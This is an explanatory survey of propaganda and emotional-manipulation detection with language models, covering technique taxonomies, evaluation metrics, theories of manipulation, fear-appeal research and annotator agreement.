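# Detecting Emotional Manipulation and Propaganda in Online Text with Language Models: Methods, Accuracy and Dual Use

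## What the detectors look for and how they are scored

Propaganda detection is a natural language processing task in which a program, called a detector, reads a news article or social media post and marks the passages that use a known rhetorical device, such as an insult, a slogan or a warning of disaster. Each device is called a propaganda technique, and the exact stretch of words where it occurs is called a span. Most early detectors worked on news articles, while later ones also cover social media, memes and parliamentary debates.

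Take an invented post about a school vaccination day:

> They want to pump this poison into our kids on Monday. Yours could be the next one in intensive care. Real parents are keeping their children home. The clinic opens at nine.

A typical detector would mark "poison" as loaded language, meaning words with a strong emotional charge. Name calling would fit nearly as well, because the word also labels the vaccine. The second sentence is an appeal to fear, and the third is a bandwagon appeal, which urges readers to do something because everyone else supposedly does it. The last sentence contains nothing to mark.

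The marks do not show whether the vaccine is safe. The sentence "The vaccine rewrites a child's DNA within six weeks" is false, but a detector would probably not mark it because its tone is calm. "Measles kills children, and yours could be next" is a fear appeal even though it opens with a true statement.

### Propaganda, persuasion and emotional appeal

Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in the textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion*, define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that furthers the propagandist's aims. "Deliberate" means planned in advance, and "systematic" means organised and methodical, like the work of a government department or an advertising campaign. They distinguish propaganda from persuasion largely by who benefits. In persuasion, as they use the word, both parties get something they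 need, and the audience changes its mind voluntarily, with access to the other side of the argument. Propagandists pursue their own ends and have to conceal them.

Under this definition, propaganda doesn't have to be false or even serve a bad cause. One of the textbook's examples is *The Battle of Midway*, the film that John Ford made for the US Navy during the Second World War. Its source was known and it was neither false nor deceitful, but it was propaganda because Ford designed it to strengthen American resolve. Disinformation is a narrower category, limited to false information that someone spreads to do harm. In *Prta*, a paper about a website that highlights propaganda techniques in the news, Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues (2020) treat the two ideas as independent. They say that propagandist news can be true or false, and harmful or harmless.

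Programs cannot easily detect propaganda defined by intent, since a post does not usually come with a record of who planned it and why. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), the report on an early competition between detectors, acknowledges that intent is hard to prove and proposes looking for techniques in the language instead. Most work on detectors takes this approach, but people whom few would call propagandists use the same techniques. When the makers of Prta ran their detector on a speech that Winston Churchill gave in May 1940, it identified heavy use of propaganda techniques, including appeals to fear and flag-waving (playing on national or group feeling). They found this understandable because Churchill was preparing the British for war.

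An emotional appeal is wording meant to make the reader feel something. The feeling may be warranted, as when a flood warning frightens people who live by the river. Manipulation, by contrast, is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Some propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and appeal to fear, are emotional appeals. Others are faults of argument, such as the straw man, which replaces an opponent's position with a weaker one and then refutes that. A straw man can be written without any emotional language.

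### From seven devices to twenty-five techniques

The practice of spotting propaganda by a checklist is much older than the software. In 1937 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a new American organisation with funding from the department-store magnate Edward Filene, printed an unsigned essay in its bulletin. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) described seven devices:

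- name calling, which attaches a bad label to a person or idea
- glittering generalities, which attach "virtue words" such as freedom or honour
- transfer, which borrows the prestige of a flag or a church
- testimonial, which borrows the word of a person or organisation
- plain folks, in which a leader poses as an ordinary person
- card stacking, which omits and distorts facts
- band wagon, which tells people to follow the crowd

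According to the essay, the devices work because they appeal to emotion rather than to reason. It called emotion "an essential part of life" but objected to propagandists using people's emotions without their knowledge, even in a good cause.

Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, traced the essay to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College and drew on his lecture material to write it. Within a few years, an estimated one million American schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach. As war approached, the columnist Max Lerner charged that the Institute was turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" whose universal scepticism helped Hitler. Other critics said that the seven devices did not distinguish good propaganda from bad. Social scientists objected that the categories overlapped, which made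 them awkward to count, and experimenters found that the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. All of these objections can also be raised against software detectors. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, sees a wider parallel between the propaganda studies of those years and today's research on misinformation.

Language-processing researchers began using the checklist in its present form in 2019. Until then, they had mostly classified whole articles, often by giving every article the reputation of the outlet that published it. This is unreliable because propagandist outlets also print straight news to gain credibility, and respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) had professional annotators mark the individual spans of text that used any of eighteen techniques.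 They defined appeal to fear, for instance, as seeking support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about the alternative, and doubt as questioning someone's credibility, as when a candidate asks of an opponent, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?"

The list of eighteen includes only techniques that can be recognised from the text alone. This rule is sensible for a program that sees only the text, but it excluded card stacking, because nobody can spot a missing fact without comparing sources. Of Miller's seven devices, card stacking was the most directly concerned with truth, and Miller's essay had already called it the hardest to detect.

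The list has kept changing since. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition in which 44 teams tested systems on 90 more articles from the same news outlets. It cut the list to 14 by merging rare techniques and dropping one. Straw man, red herring (bringing in an irrelevant topic) and whataboutism (answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) became a single category. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) expanded the list to 22 to cover images too, which brought back transfer from the 1937 list. A 2023 version had 23 techniques in six groups. The current version has 25, adding appeal to pity and false equivalence. Its six groups are attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov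 and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to Bulgarian, Polish and Russian texts. Many researchers now use the term "persuasion technique" instead of "propaganda technique".

Some entries are broader than their names suggest. Appeal to authority covers citing a genuine expert as well as a bogus one, if the text relies on the expert's authority to justify a conclusion. Questioning the reputation means attacking someone's moral character, and Piskorski and colleagues state that it doesn't matter whether the charge is true. A detector's flag therefore doesn't prove that the argument is bad or that the claim is false.

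Misinformation uses much of the same rhetoric. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) lists 48 strategies found in claims that fact-checkers had examined, and 20 of the 23 techniques on the 2023 list have a full or partial counterpart among them. Misinformers also degrade or fake evidence, and the technique lists mostly leave these strategies out.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

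A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words go together. One of the two common ways to turn a language model into a detector is fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task. Prta's makers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on about 350,000 words of news in which annotators had marked the eighteen techniques.

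Prompting means giving a model written instructions without training it further. The instructions can be elaborate. A prompt in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) describes the model as an expert in communication and political science, defines fourteen techniques with an example of each, and warns against misidentifying them. A prompt with no worked examples is usually called "zero-shot" and a prompt with one is called "one-shot", terms also used in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024).

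Some detectors give a confidence value for each passage they flag and let the user choose a threshold. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights a sentence only if its confidence value meets a threshold the user sets with a slider. Moving the slider changes both the number of mistakes and the balance between false highlights and missed sentences.

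### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a detector checks 100 posts, 20 of which contain a fear appeal. It flags 30 posts, 15 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a fear appeal | 15 | 5 |
| Contains no fear appeal | 15 | 65 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag: 15 out of 30, or 0.50. Recall is the share of posts with a fear appeal that the detector found: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1:

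F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

F1 is harder to game than an ordinary average of precision and recall, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that flagged all 100 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average would be 0.60, but the F1 would be only 0.33.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the detector wrongly flags, which in this table is 15 out of 80, or about 0.19. The base rate is the share of all posts that really contain a fear appeal, here 0.20.

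A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall, because it removes false alarms and loses some genuine cases. Detectors also differ in which of the two measures they do better on. Among the older models that *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) compared on the same news articles, Gemini Flash 2.5 with a simple prompt had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.54, while a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.72. Gemini has the better F1 (0.64 against 0.55), but somebody who wanted to avoid false accusations might still choose GPT-3.5.

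A detector has a separate F1 score for each technique, and researchers combine these into a single score. Macro-F1 is the plain average, so rare techniques count as much as common ones. A detector that scored 0.80 on loaded language, 0.60 on appeal to fear and 0.10 on straw man would have a macro-F1 of 0.50. Micro-F1 is calculated from all the individual decisions pooled together, so common techniques dominate it. The choice matters a good deal because some techniques are much more common than others, with 2,547 instances of loaded language in the 2019 news collection and 15 of straw man. The classifier in the browser tool, tested on 23 techniques in nine languages, has a micro-F1 of about 0.42 and a macro-F1 of about 0.24.

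Scoring also depends on whether a detector must name the techniques that occur somewhere in an article or find the exact words. An all-or-nothing score would be harsh for the second task, so the 2020 competition gave partial credit for overlap. If the annotators had marked "stupid and petty", a detector that marked only "stupid" earned part of the score. All these scores measure agreement with human annotators, who often disagree among themselves.

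### Dual use

Dual use is the capacity of one tool or finding to serve both protective and harmful ends. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define it more narrowly for language technology, as the malicious reuse of something developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes accidents, such as a detector wrongly flagging an honest post. They also surveyed people who work in the field and received 48 complete responses, mostly from Europe and North America. Respondents often named manipulation and surveillance as harms they feared from their own areas of work, and some named censorship. About 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, just under a third, took no steps to prevent misuse. The sample is small, and people who completed the survey were probably more concerned about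 dual use than most.

A propaganda detector can be misused in two main ways. Someone who wants to frighten readers can run several drafts through it and publish the one with the strongest fear appeal, or reword a message until the detector no longer flags it. Censors can run it, unaltered, over a stream of posts to decide what to delete or whom to investigate. Because a technique label does not depend on whether a claim is true, the detector could flag an accurate warning about a real danger as well as a hoax. State censorship fits awkwardly within Kaffee and colleagues' definition, which excludes harms that those in power regard as justified, such as penalties for breaking a government's rules. The broader definition includes it.

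## Can a text show that it bypasses reasoning?

Much of the case for today's detectors rests on the idea, close to the one in Clyde Miller's 1937 essay, that certain wording arouses fear or anger, which weakens readers' reasoning and leads them to accept something they would have rejected after careful thought. A detector that reads only the text has direct evidence of the wording, but not of how readers feel, how they reason or what they end up accepting. What it can infer about these depends on what counts as manipulation and on how fear and anger affect thinking.

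### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most competing accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Bypassing reason is the closest to Miller's idea. Taken literally, it fits the popular image of subliminal advertising, where a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a Coke. Hardly any online post works like this, since even a crude scare story gives readers a danger to think about, and often something to do about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers misdirection but leaves out guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which people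 commonly call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. In the invented vaccination post, for example, the pressure is open in the line "Real parents are keeping their children home".

Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs, but the picture still isn't obviously manipulative.

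According to the trickery account, which Noggle put forward in 1996, beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet, and a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him unwarranted suspicions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Supporters of the account disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle's test in 1996 was whether the manipulator thought the belief or emotion was faulty, while others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether it really is faulty. A campaigner who sincerely believes that a vaccine is poison would not be manipulating anyone in Noggle's sense, but might be in Hanna's.

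Pressure is easier to picture face to face. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly to avoid upsetting the doctor. The doctor has neither forced nor convinced the patient. Most philosophers who discuss pressure see it as one of several forms of manipulation.

All of this assumes that a manipulator intends to influence people in a particular way, but online there may be no such person. A platform's software can test many versions of a notification and keep whichever gets the most clicks, without anyone having decided to frighten people. Michael Klenk's account fits such cases better. He argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they use whatever method works and disregard whether it shows the other person any reason to agree. On this view, the fault lies in how somebody chose the words, which a reader of the finished post can't observe.

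### When an emotion fits the facts

Miller's contrast between emotion and reason is open to question. Someone who sees flames on the stairs and feels no fear has failed to grasp the situation. Fear would be a response to a fact, and it would turn the person's attention to the exit. Noggle's standard allows for this, since it rules out only emotions that are inappropriate to the situation.

In *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, the psychologists Han, Lerner and Keltner (2007) draw a related distinction between integral emotions, which bear on the decision at hand, and incidental ones, which come from somewhere else. When someone is deciding whether to take a gamble, fear of losing money is integral, while a bad mood caused by the weather is incidental. They add that emotion does not always bias judgement, and that integral emotions are necessary for making moral decisions well.

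If some emotional appeals are rational, defining manipulation as "bypassing reason" doesn't help much. We would still have to work out which appeals are manipulative, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. An appeal can also arouse the right emotion to the wrong degree. A one-in-a-million side effect may warrant mild concern but not terror, so a detector would have to account for the size of the risk as well as the tone of the warning.

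### Four things a detector might measure

People who build or use a "fear detector" could have any of four targets in mind:

- The emotion expressed. "I was terrified when the river rose" expresses fear, but the writer may only be telling a story.
- The emotion the writer tries to arouse. "The river will reach your street by midnight" has no emotional words in it, and the writer may well want to frighten people.
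- The emotion the reader feels. The same sentence will alarm someone in a basement flat more than someone who lives on a hill.
- Manipulation. This requires something further, such as a fear that doesn't fit the facts, or a writer who doesn't care whether it does.

Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, make similar distinctions for fear speech. They define it as deliberate communication that portrays an entity, such as a group or an institution, as a threat, with the primary aim of evoking fear or concern. They borrow from speech act theory, which separates the literal content of an utterance from the speaker's intention and from the effect on the audience. They treat fear speech as mainly a matter of intention and consider the effect much harder to measure, because researchers can usually only estimate it from annotators' judgements or from replies to the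 post.

Existing datasets rarely separate these targets. Shankaran and colleagues found 37 datasets that could support work on fear speech, with labels drawn mostly from research on propaganda and on framing (how a text presents an issue). They excluded emotion-recognition datasets because a text can express fear without being fear speech. A dataset on a related topic could qualify if it captured just one of the three parts of their definition: strategic language, the portrayal of a threat, or the aim of evoking fear. A detector trained on such data may therefore have learned to recognise descriptions of threats, regardless of the writer's aim. Only 13 of the 37 datasets came with their annotation guidelines, so it is often hard to tell what a label was supposed to mean.

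### One warning, two towns

Here are two invented posts:

> Do not drink the tap water in Ashby tonight. The treatment plant has failed and children are already in hospital. Collect bottled water from the school and warn your neighbours.

> Do not drink the tap water in Colby tonight. The treatment plant has failed and children are already in hospital. Collect bottled water from the school and warn your neighbours.

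Suppose an engineer at the Ashby plant wrote the first post after seeing the test results, and somebody who knows that Colby's water is clean wrote the second to start a panic. Both writers mean to frighten people, and a good detector would correctly mark an appeal to fear in both posts. But although the posts differ only in the name of the town, the fear is fitting only in Ashby.

A post can also be false but honest, as the Ashby post would be if the engineer had misread the results. Nor does the intent to manipulate guarantee an effect on readers. People in Colby who had already heard from the water company might laugh at the hoaxer's post, and the attempt to manipulate them would have failed. Similarly, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the frequency of manipulative cues in AI-written persuasion did not consistently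 predict whether people changed their minds.

A tool that could look up the water company's announcements or the account's history might well tell the two posts apart, but it would be using evidence from outside the text. Some texts do contain signs of a hoax, such as a contradiction or a claim that a language model can identify as false from its training. The Colby post has neither of these signs, which a careful hoaxer would avoid.

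### Anger, fear and sadness work differently

The idea that emotion weakens reasoning also ignores the differences between emotions. According to appraisal theory, each emotion goes with a particular way of interpreting a situation. Han and colleagues argue that people carry this interpretation over to later judgements, even unrelated ones. The table lists some of the findings they review.

| Emotion | Typical interpretation | What people did in experiments |
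|---|---|---|
| Anger | It is clear what happened, and a person was in control | Blamed individuals; relied more on whether a source was an expert |
| Fear or anxiety | It is unclear what is happening, and circumstances are in control | Chose a safer job with lower rewards; relied less on whether a source was an expert |
| Sadness | Something is lost, and circumstances are in control | Blamed circumstances; chose a riskier job with higher rewards |

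Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton asked people to write about past events that had made them either angry or worried, then gave them a seemingly unrelated opinion survey. The angry participants relied more than the worried ones on the source's expertise, which psychologists treat as a mental shortcut. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that anger leads to shallower thinking and fear to deeper thinking, because frightened people feel uncertain. If they are right, an appeal to fear could make some readers reason more.

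These experiments mostly used incidental emotions, because researchers can create them separately from the decision they want to study. The findings may not carry over to a frightening post about a vaccine, where the fear is about the vaccine itself. They apply more directly to a post that makes readers angry about one thing and then presents another for them to judge.

Other research links anxiety to a search for information. Shankaran and colleagues summarise it as showing that anxious people become more cautious and pay closer attention to messages. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, cite earlier work in which anxious people were more willing to accept new information and angry people were averse to it. Accepting new information helps if good information is available, but early in a pandemic, when rumours circulate before scientists have published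 anything, an anxious reader may accept the rumours. Anxiety can therefore help or harm a reader depending on what else there is to read, which a detector cannot determine from a single post.

### What fear appeals achieve

Health researchers have studied fear appeals for decades, mainly to find out whether they get people to stop smoking, drive safely or go for cancer screening. One of the main theories is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, readers judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they feel threatened and able to act, they try to deal with the danger. If they feel threatened but helpless, they try to deal with their fear instead by denying or avoiding the message, so they stop thinking about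 the danger without being persuaded.

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The overall effect of fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), meaning that the averages of the fear-appeal and comparison groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is fairly small, and it varied a lot between studies.

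Messages that told people they could protect themselves had an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that did not. Because the second effect is still positive, Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the stronger prediction that fear without a remedy backfires. They also found no gain from raising a message's level of fear from moderate to high (*d* = −0.05). That comparison used only 21 samples, and its confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. These results do not justify assuming that a post with a higher fear score is more persuasive.

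*Threatening communication*, another meta-analysis, reaches a less favourable conclusion. It included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Six studies are not many, but the stricter design is better suited to testing whether the effects of threat and efficacy depend on each other. The two analyses disagree mostly about frightening messages that give people no effective way to respond. Both found that fear works when the message does give them one.

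Neither result shows that fear appeals bypass reasoning. Somebody who quits smoking after learning that it kills may have reasoned well. Tannenbaum and colleagues say they studied the fear depicted in messages, not the fear people felt, which was measured in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those samples, the messages increased people's fear by a full standard deviation, but that doesn't show that fear was what persuaded them. Most of this research is also about health and safety campaigns, whose advice is usually sound, but a hoaxer can use the same method to promote a useless remedy for a fake danger.

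### Emotion and belief in false news

Studies of headlines give more direct evidence. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022) showed political headlines, half of them false, to 998 people recruited online. The participants marked any emotions they felt and judged whether the event had really happened. They were more likely to believe a headline, true or false, when they felt some emotion about it. The increase was larger for false headlines, so they were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The exception was anger, which was associated with better judgement, but only about headlines that ran against the reader's own politics.

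These are correlations, and Bago and colleagues mention a possible statistical cause: people already believed most of the true headlines, which left less room for that belief to grow. They then tested whether controlling emotion would help. An experiment with about 1,000 people found weak evidence that participants judged headlines better when told not to let their feelings show, but two replications with about 3,000 people each found no benefit. This counts against the simple view that emotion stops people from spotting falsehoods, but doesn't refute it, because people can hide a feeling they still have and the experiments did not check whether the instructions made anyone less emotional.

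Judgement can also affect emotion. Lühring and colleagues asked 422 people in Austria about true and false Covid-19 news. Participants' mood over the previous few days had no detectable relation to how well they told the two apart. False items made them angrier than true ones, often because they had recognised the items as false. The sample was well educated and leaned left, with only four people placing themselves on the right, and anger probably means something different among people who believe the false claims. But in a group like this one, a detector that predicted reader anger perfectly would partly be finding posts that had not deceived their readers.

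The evidence on anger is mixed. Dolan's (2026) news report *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* describes a study in which anger and sadness increased trust. Anger may also affect sharing separately from belief. Another news report by Dolan, *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, describes research suggesting that morally angry people share misinformation faster and pay less attention to its source.

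### What a text-only detector can claim

A detector that sees only the text can at best claim that a passage portrays a threat or uses wording people would recognise as an appeal to fear. With suitable training data, it might also predict how frightening a typical reader would find the passage. It can't generally establish that the fear is unwarranted, that the writer knows this, or that the passage has impaired anyone's reasoning. The text can therefore support the label "This post appeals to fear", but generally not "This post is manipulating you".

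Defenders of detectors can reply that a warning sign can be useful without being proof. Doctors measure blood pressure because high blood pressure makes a stroke more likely, even though it doesn't make one certain. Some philosophers take a similarly practical view of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the particular feature that bothers people and asking whether it is a problem. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that an influence is more clearly manipulative the more it has of certain features, such as exploiting a weakness or not being transparent. A detector could look for some of these features.

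This seems right for features that a reader can check. Shankaran and colleagues give the example "Refugees are going to destroy our country again". The word "again" presupposes that refugees have destroyed the country before, and the sentence contains no argument for that claim. Pointing this out helps the reader whatever the writer's motives were.

Emotion in general is a less convincing sign of manipulation. A warning sign is only informative if it appears more often when the problem is present. In the headline study by Bago and colleagues, people felt some emotion in 69.9% of their encounters with false headlines and 68.7% with true ones, so their emotional responses were almost no help in telling whether a headline was true. Other material might show a bigger difference, because the researchers chose the 24 headlines and falsehood isn't the same as manipulation. Anyone who offers emotional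 wording as a sign of manipulation needs to show that it is more common in manipulative posts than in others of the kind the detector will be used on.

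## How people label emotional appeals, and how far they agree

Before researchers can test whether emotional wording is more common in manipulative posts, someone has to label the posts that contain it. Fine-tuned detectors learn from these labels, and researchers score all detectors against them. A detector therefore loses precision if it finds a fear appeal that the annotators overlooked, and loses recall if it rightly ignores a harmless sentence that they marked.

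### Labels taken from the outlet

The easiest way to label an article is by its outlet's rating, as most researchers did before 2019. In 2017, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues used a collection of trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda labelled this way. According to Da San Martino and colleagues, its articles came from eight outlets, two of them propagandist.

Labelling articles by outlet mislabels the straight news that propagandist outlets print, and it can also train a detector to recognise the outlet instead of propaganda. If one of the two propagandist sites ended every article with a request for donations, a model could score well by spotting the request and learn nothing about propaganda. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, cite earlier experiments suggesting that models trained on outlet labels may learn to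 predict an article's source.

High scores on such collections are therefore hard to interpret. Creanga and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.98 on QProp, which labels whole articles as propaganda or not, while their own best system reached 0.64 at naming the techniques in an article. Part of the gap arises because choosing among 14 techniques is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer.

Da San Martino and colleagues think that outlet labels can still help train a detector but can't test one fairly. Outlet labels are of little use even for training a detector of emotional appeals, because they don't show which sentence contains the appeal.

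### Labels on exact passages

Labelling spans avoids much of this, but takes far more work. Da San Martino and colleagues collected 451 news articles in 2019 for the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. They first tried crowdsourcing the labels to untrained people online, but found that the average annotator was unlikely to see propaganda in a text that matched their own beliefs.

They then hired A Data Pro, a Bulgarian text-labelling company. Two annotators read each article independently and marked every span that contained one of the eighteen techniques. They had definitions, examples and a flowchart that began by separating faulty reasoning from emotional appeals. The two then met a third person, called a consolidator, to discuss all the marked spans and agree on a final version. Two teams of three covered about 220 articles each, so six people labelled the whole collection. The work took 395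 working hours, or roughly 53 minutes per article.

Da San Martino and colleagues still chose the articles by outlet, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that profiles news organisations. Of the 451 articles, 372 came from 13 outlets rated propagandist, and one of these, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. A detector trained on the collection learns heavily from Freedom Outpost's usual subjects and insults, so it may do worse on other kinds of propaganda.

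The 2020 competition used an extended version with 536 articles and 8,981 marked instances. The annotators still labelled all eighteen techniques, and the organisers merged the rare ones afterwards. They combined bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum*, which attacks an idea by pointing out that hated people like it. Da San Martino and colleagues reasoned that both techniques rely on an idea's popularity with some group.

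At least three experts who had not worked on the original labelling rechecked every span in the 90 articles of the final test. These articles ended up with about 4.4 marked instances per thousand characters, compared with 2.9 in the training articles. The test articles may have contained more propaganda, but the experts may also have added instances that the first annotators missed. If so, the fine-tuned detectors were trained on less complete labels than they were tested on.

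### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of annotator agreement is the percentage of items on which two people agree, but it is misleading when they are looking for something rare. Suppose two people each flag 10 out of 100 posts at random. They will agree on about 82 of them, because both leave most posts unflagged. Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. The formula for kappa is:

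κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people had agreed on 91 posts, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Spans need a more elaborate measure, because annotators choose where each span starts and ends as well as what to call it. Da San Martino and colleagues used gamma, which Yann Mathet and two colleagues published in 2015. To calculate it, researchers pair up the two annotators' spans in whatever way gives the smallest total mismatch. A pair adds to the mismatch if the edges don't line up or the labels differ, and a span without a partner adds a fixed penalty. They then estimate how much mismatch would arise by chance, and compare the two:

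γ = 1 − observed mismatch / expected mismatch

A gamma of 0.28 therefore means that the mismatch was 72% of what chance would produce.

Before consolidation, the two teams had gamma agreement scores of 0.24 and 0.28. Da San Martino and colleagues considered these scores low, even though they regarded gamma as a pessimistic measure. Comparing only the positions of the spans, without their labels, raised the scores to just 0.30 and 0.34, so most of the disagreement was about where the propaganda was rather than how to label it.

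The report on the 2020 competition gives a higher figure of about 0.6, which measures how closely each annotator's labels matched the final labels that the same annotator helped to decide in discussion. Individual results run from 0.39 to 0.74. Creanga and colleagues incorrectly repeat the figure as the agreement between annotators. Two new annotators working separately would probably agree less.

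Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed something. In the first stage, the annotators marked 11,122 instances that their partner did not, and 5,921 of these (53%) were kept in the final version. The final version has 7,485 instances, so most seem to be ones that only one of two trained annotators marked at first. A third annotator would presumably have found more.

Jose and Greenstadt tested language models on the collection and raised the possibility that some of the models' many false positives were real instances that the annotators had overlooked. To find out, people would have to judge those false positives, ideally without knowing where they came from.

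### Fear has a label, anger does not

The guidelines by Piskorski and colleagues belong to a larger project. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, describe the resulting collection of 1,612 articles in six languages, with more than 37,000 marked spans. The English part reuses the 536 articles from the 2020 competition. The project divided its 23 techniques into six groups:

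| Group | What the writer does | Techniques | Share of spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person, group or thing instead of the argument | Name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | 39.8% |
| Justification | Backs up a statement with an appeal | Flag-waving; appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice | 12.0% |
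| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism | 2.2% |
| Simplification | Oversimplifies causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma | 4.4% |
| Call | Urges readers to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time | 5.4% |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition | 36.3% |

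Appeal to fear or prejudice makes up 4.8% of the spans. The label covers passages that promote or reject an idea through fear or repulsion, so it mixes frightening passages with disgusting ones. Anxiety has no label of its own. The 2019 definition of appeal to fear mentioned anxiety and panic, but the 2023 definition leaves out anxiety.

Anger doesn't have a label either. A passage meant to make readers angry would probably fall under name calling, questioning the reputation or loaded language. But these categories also include other content, such as flattering labels and positive loaded language, so researchers can't use them to count posts that stir up anger. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* lists 25 techniques and adds appeal to pity, but it has no label for anger. This is a serious gap if, as the psychological research suggests, anger and fear affect people's thinking differently.

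*Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models* (Sabol and Horák, 2025) describes a Czech collection with one label for fear-mongering, which is about future threats, and another for "emotions", which mostly concerns the present or the past. The second label includes anger and indignation, as well as regret and compassion.

Sabol and Horák tested whether language models could add more span labels to the collection. Two annotators judged passages marked by earlier annotators or by one of two models. Their agreement (kappa) on fear-mongering was 0.58 with one model and 0.62 with the other, but on emotions it was only about 0.40 with both, even though approving a marked passage is easier than finding one. They also rejected the earlier human labels in 11 of 44 judgements on emotions, compared with 2 of 44 on fear-mongering. The sample was small, at about thirty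 paragraphs per technique.

In *PropaInsight*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had two professional annotators read 79 articles from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and name the emotions the text was meant to evoke, by completing the sentence "Make the readers feel [emotion] about [something]". For a passage about a sailor who went to prison while Hillary Clinton escaped prosecution, the emotion was "indignant".

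Open answers let annotators record anger and anxiety, but they are hard to compare, and Liu and colleagues give no agreement score. The annotators also saw a suggestion from GPT-4, which they kept in 75.1% of cases. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions were good, but people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would never have written themselves. If so, testing a detector on these labels partly measures how well it agrees with GPT-4.

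### Noise or a real difference between readers

The 2023 project tried hard to make its labels consistent. Its roughly 40 annotators, most of whom had done similar work before, read 60 pages of guidelines, practised on sample articles and received weekly reports comparing their labels with their partners'. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was still just 0.342 before the labels were merged, well below the recommended minimum of 0.667. Two of the more experienced annotators, who acted as curators for the Italian articles, reached 0.588.

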